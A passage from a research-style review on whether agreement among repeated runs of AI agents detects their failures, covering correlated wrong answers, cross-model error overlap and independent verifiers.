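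The highest possible AUROC also depends on the label. In the Django example, using each task's failure rate to predict individual runs gives an AUROC of 0.90. Using it to predict whether at least half of a task's runs succeed gives an AUROC of 1, because that label doesn't depend on the luck of one run. The average of 0.811 in *GraphACM* is therefore not directly comparable with the average of 0.686 for judged outcome agreement in Bouchard and Chauhan's study, which also used different models and tasks. Yagubyan's result can't be ranked with these because it compares the share of correct runs between groups and has no AUROC.

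### Which decision can each signal support?

For a system that withholds doubtful answers, the difficulty of a task is a good reason to withhold its answer, even if the detector can't identify why the answer is likely to be wrong. Pooled AUROC is therefore suitable, provided that it measures how well the detector predicts whether the answer the system would return is wrong. But a detector that mainly recognises difficulty will do worse for a company whose tasks are all about equally hard than on a benchmark that mixes easy and very hard ones.

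Deciding where to allocate compute also requires task-level information. Tasks with low agreement scores can be sent to a stronger model or a person, but those scores are available only after several runs. An estimate based on the task description or on another model's record is available before the first run. Agreement also doesn't show whether more runs would help, and in task B they would probably produce the same wrong answer.

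Stopping a run requires evidence from that run while there is still something to save, and a better use for the remaining tokens. The agreement scores in these studies can't provide this evidence because they compare completed runs. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that their results don't show whether acting on a score during a run would prevent harm.

Choosing among finished runs also requires a signal that separates good runs from bad ones on the same task, but it can't disrupt a run that is going well. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that always picking the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotpotQA from 57% to 68%, compared with 64.7% for perfectly targeted intervention. Agreement alone can't show which of two runs is better, because each agrees or disagrees with the other equally. Choosing by agreement takes at least three runs, and it picks a correct one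 only if the correct answer is the most common.

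## How often do repeated runs agree on a wrong result?

On some tasks, an agent gives the same wrong answer in most of its runs. A detector based on agreement then rates the task as safe, and more runs strengthen that rating. As the number of runs grows, the share of runs that agree approaches the probability of the agent's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose an agent gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Adding more runs to a majority vote then makes it less likely to pick the correct answer.

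| Runs | Chance that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |

After 101 runs, the agreement share will be close to 0.6. This accurately measures how consistently the agent gives its most common answer, but the share would be the same if that answer were right. Repetition averages out random errors because each run samples its own tokens, but errors caused by the model, prompt or tools remain because all the runs share them.

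Software engineers met a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Across a million random tests, 23 of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and runs of a single agent have much more in common than those students did.

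### Consistently wrong tasks on HotpotQA

In his HotpotQA study, Mehta counted a question as consistently wrong if ten runs used at most two different action sequences and their most common answer was wrong. This happened on 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model. Because this definition measures agreement in actions, not answers, the last column of the table gives the share of wrong majority votes in which all five runs gave the same answer, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

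| Model | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Error rate on consistent questions | Errors with at most two sequences | Errors with five matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 9.0% | 12.8% | 46% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 32% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 5.5% | 18.0% | 25% | 22% |

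These figures limit what filtering can achieve. Claude's runs were consistent on 77.5% of questions and consistent but wrong on 10%, so 12.9% of its consistent answers were wrong. Without a filter, its most common answer was wrong on 16.5% of questions. The filter therefore discards more than a fifth of the questions to cut the error rate by less than a quarter. Requiring more runs to agree barely helps. When Mehta required five matching answers instead of three, Claude's error rate fell from 12.2% to 11.6%, while its coverage fell from 61.8% to 55.4%.

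Claude's errors are the most uniform across runs when we compare actions, while Gemini's are the most uniform when we compare answers. All five runs give the same wrong answer in 54% of Gemini's errors, so the AUROC of answer agreement cannot exceed about 0.73 for that model.

Some of the consistent errors are grading mistakes. Across the four models, 52 of the 67 consistently wrong cases came from the 36 hardest questions. This is partly circular, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. One annotator judged about 30% of the 52 answers to be correct but worded differently from the key. Claude had 16 of the 52. If the same 30% applies to those 16, about five of Claude's 20 consistent errors were correct answers, and its error rate on the questions it answered consistently drops from 12.9% to 9.7%.

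When a model's ten runs on a hard question varied across four or more sequences, at least one run was correct in 27 of 69 cases. But voting rarely selected the correct runs. Voting over three runs changed accuracy on hard questions by between −1.4 and +0.9 points.

### Repeated wrong fixes in software

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested every patch (a proposed code change) that the agents submitted. The table shows the number of issues on which all five runs submitted a failed patch and, for comparison, the number we would expect if a model were equally likely to submit a failed patch on every issue.

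| Model | Runs that solved the issue | Issues with five failed patches | Expected number | Share of unsuccessful runs from these issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | below 0.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 2.7 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 | 17 | 80% |

Failures concentrate on particular issues. In one, the Astropy library silently converted a type of array when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way, and all five of its patches failed too.

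Five patches can all fail without containing the same mistake, however. Mehta argues that they usually do contain the same one, because patches for the same failed issue shared 36% to 67% of their code tokens on average, while patches for different issues shared 5% to 10%. But any two patches for one issue, right or wrong, are likely to edit the same files and reuse the same names. Mehta also measured textual similarity, which averaged 0.18 to 0.39 on the repeatedly failed issues and 0.13 to 0.42 over all issues. It was slightly lower on the failed issues for every model except Claude. If both sets of figures use the same formula, wrong patches were about as similar to each other as patches in general.

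A chart in the study supports Mehta's view, showing more similarity on these issues than on issues where no run succeeded and only some runs submitted a patch. GPT-5 had no issues of the second kind, so the comparison leaves out one of the two models with the most repeated failures. The counts of repeated failure are solid, but it is less certain how often the agent repeated the same mistake.

On other coding tasks, many failures occur in only some runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the number of tasks that models solved in at least one of three runs was two to three times the number they solved in all three. Models therefore failed at least once on half to two thirds of the tasks they could solve, and comparing runs might flag those failures.

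### Stable behaviour without correct results

Even if similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct answer, the model's hidden states (its internal activations) might still distinguish justified confidence from a repeated mistake. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. They measured how similar the hidden states were across runs at the fourth step, and compared this with the coefficient of variation of run length (the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean).

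Questions with more similar hidden states had less variable run lengths (r = −0.35). Much of this link probably comes from the documents the agent read. Similarity of the retrieved text predicted this variability better (r = −0.63), and after Mehta and Datta controlled for it, hidden-state similarity did not significantly improve the prediction.

The similarity between hidden states did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on 21 questions that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating one answer, a difference that chance could explain.

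Strict grading may explain part of this result. Mehta and Datta counted 23 questions as wrong in all ten runs, so accuracy could be at most 77%. In a later experiment with the same model on 100 HotpotQA questions, they accepted looser matches to the answer key and measured 92.3% accuracy. If these were the same questions, most of the 23 had acceptable answers, and there were far fewer confident errors than first counted.

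That later experiment also tested whether making an agent more consistent makes it more accurate. Telling the agent to commit to one strategy reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with a neutral prompt of equal length, but accuracy hardly changed (90.8% against 90.2%).

Repeated runs agree perfectly when an agent fails every time. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to existing code, one agent built on GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0.0 in all five repetitions. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such failures can inflate a measure of agreement. The researchers took 12 points at which an agent had failed a task and had three versions of GPT-5.6 try to recover from each. The versions could retry, check the result or hand over to a new agent, and they tried each option eight times. The researchers recorded which option did best,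 including ties, and measured how often independent sets of attempts had the same best option or options.

With one attempt per option, the Luna version had 85.4% agreement, but the winning options succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. Every match was a tie in which all the options had failed. For example, if each attempt fails 97% of the time, all six attempts in two sets of three fail with probability 0.97⁶, or 83%, and both sets then show a tie.

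Xu and colleagues prove that a record of winners alone cannot reveal the success rate. Two options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of winners as two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time, because swapping successes with failures and then exchanging the options turns one case into the other and leaves the same option ahead by the same amount. When the researchers chose by agreement, the success rate was 1.3%, compared with 6.5% when they chose by average result. This case is extreme because every task started from a failure and more than half of the attempts broke the recovery protocol. It also concerns agreement on which option is best, not agreement on an answer.

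Defects outside the model can affect every run too. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested an unfinished audit system that passes documents through several stages. They ran it 220 times on 120 sets of synthetic documents, some with planted errors. A fault in how the stages fitted together appeared in every run, with a coefficient of variation of 0.00, while the coefficient for defects within single stages was 0.02. These defects hid the planted errors, so the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones.

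A detector that looks for disagreement would classify a fault like this as normal behaviour. Boston and colleagues found it with a monitor that checked the system's structure. Their runs covered many different documents, so the figures do not measure agreement between repeated runs of one task. However, a fault that appears on every document would also appear in every repetition.

### Does the problem grow as models improve?

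A better model may get fewer tasks consistently wrong, while a larger share of the errors it still makes are consistent across runs. In that case the model is safer to use, but comparing runs catches a smaller share of its failures.

Claude was the most accurate model in both of Mehta's studies, but it had the most repeated errors in only one. On HotpotQA, it had the most consistently wrong questions and the largest share of consistent errors, measured by actions. On SWE-bench, it repeatedly failed far fewer issues than GPT-5 or Llama, and those issues made up a smaller share of its failures. Four models from different companies are too few to show a trend in either study.

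The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models released from 2024 to mid-2026. A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four of five succeed. Outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is evidence that agents do not simply become more consistent as they improve.

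The consistency score doesn't directly show how often runs agree on a wrong result, because a model that fails a task five times scores the same as one that solves it five times. Smaller models may score well partly because they fail more tasks every time. On GAIA, consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models, possibly for the same reason. The five graded runs per task could be used to count the tasks a model always fails, but that count would include tasks where the runs fail in different ways.

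The evidence that more capable models agree on wrong answers more often is stronger for single answers without tools. Ding found that agreement was a poorer guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for its smaller version. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this pattern, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong.

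It is plausible that the problem is growing for agents, but this is unproven because none of these studies counts consistently wrong tasks across successive versions of one model.

### Would different models expose the error?

Different models often share the same misconception, which limits how much comparing their runs can help. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

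*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model at 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, though, at least one model was right, so for most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model disagreed with the majority and was right. A failure detector could use that disagreement, which a vote discards, unless the models disagree just as often on questions the majority gets right.

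Different models provide more independent evidence than repeated runs of one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

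*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using different models and programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Shared failures limit the benefit of combining different agents, but a vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

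Mehta's software tasks also contain both kinds of error. Eight of the 50 issues went unsolved in every run of every model. On seven issues, at least three of the four models produced five failed patches each, and on another 16, only one model did. Comparison with another model might expose the errors on those 16, but it is much less likely to help where every model fails.

The effect also occurs outside language models. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined two conventional classifiers, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, to rate the severity of network attacks. The system made 17,000 errors on 82,332 cases, and the two classifiers agreed in 57.2% of those errors. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% if their errors had been independent. The classifiers used different methods but learned from the same data and features.

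Disagreement was still informative, since the 14% of cases on which the classifiers disagreed contained about 43% of the errors. When McDonnell and colleagues made the random forest stronger, disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases, and the share of errors that occurred where the classifiers agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. On hospital data, that share was lower, at 39%, and rose by only 0.3 points. These changes fit the idea that agreement becomes less useful as classifiers improve, but they are small, and the classifiers are not language-model agents.

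### Do different prompts or end-state checks help?

Mehta tested two prompts meant to prevent misreadings before the agent edited any code. The first had the agent state its understanding of the bug and its plan. With this prompt, Claude's success rate barely changed (65.2% to 64.8%) and GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second had GPT-5 write and run a failing test before making the fix. Its success rate stayed at 44%, although the number of issues with five failed patches fell from 19 to 16.

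These experiments show that a prompt may not correct a misreading, but not whether runs with different prompts would disagree about it. Disagreement alone is enough for a detector, and some evidence suggests that changing the runs increases it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that rewording questions usually increased disagreement, and Soudani and colleagues improved failure detection on HotpotQA by disturbing runs partway through. Neither result is broken out for consistently wrong tasks, so the benefit for these tasks is unknown.

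Comparing the end states of repeated runs, like comparing their answers, misses errors that every run makes. If every run orders the same wrong lamp, the final databases will match. To catch this, a check has to compare the result with what the task requires, using information that does not come from the agent's own interpretation. Dubey's code checks did this for tasks with known arithmetic and required calls, and caught over 90% of failures.

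Agents do not reliably make such checks themselves. In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent began, but all four models still changed the code in 60% to 90% of runs.

A separate verifier can write the checks instead. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small software services and write tests for them. The same model, in a new context, then wrote more tests from the specification before seeing the code, and added others after seeing it. The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of a set of 46 faults, and the verifier's tests detected 95.4%. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the figure was 85.1%, so using a different provider's model brought no advantage here, though the two models may also differ in ability.

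All the services that Claude built were correct, so the experiment used 46 faults that the researchers and other models had planted. It shows that a new context can reveal gaps in testing, but not that it can reveal a misreading that the builder and verifier share. The extra tests also caused false alarms. Even after the researchers corrected an error in their test software, the same-model verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

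The verifier did find some ambiguities that could lead to a shared misreading. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification. The verifier, working from the specification alone, asked about two of them in several runs, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The builder's tests never exposed either one. A person can answer such questions before the agent repeats the same guess in every run.
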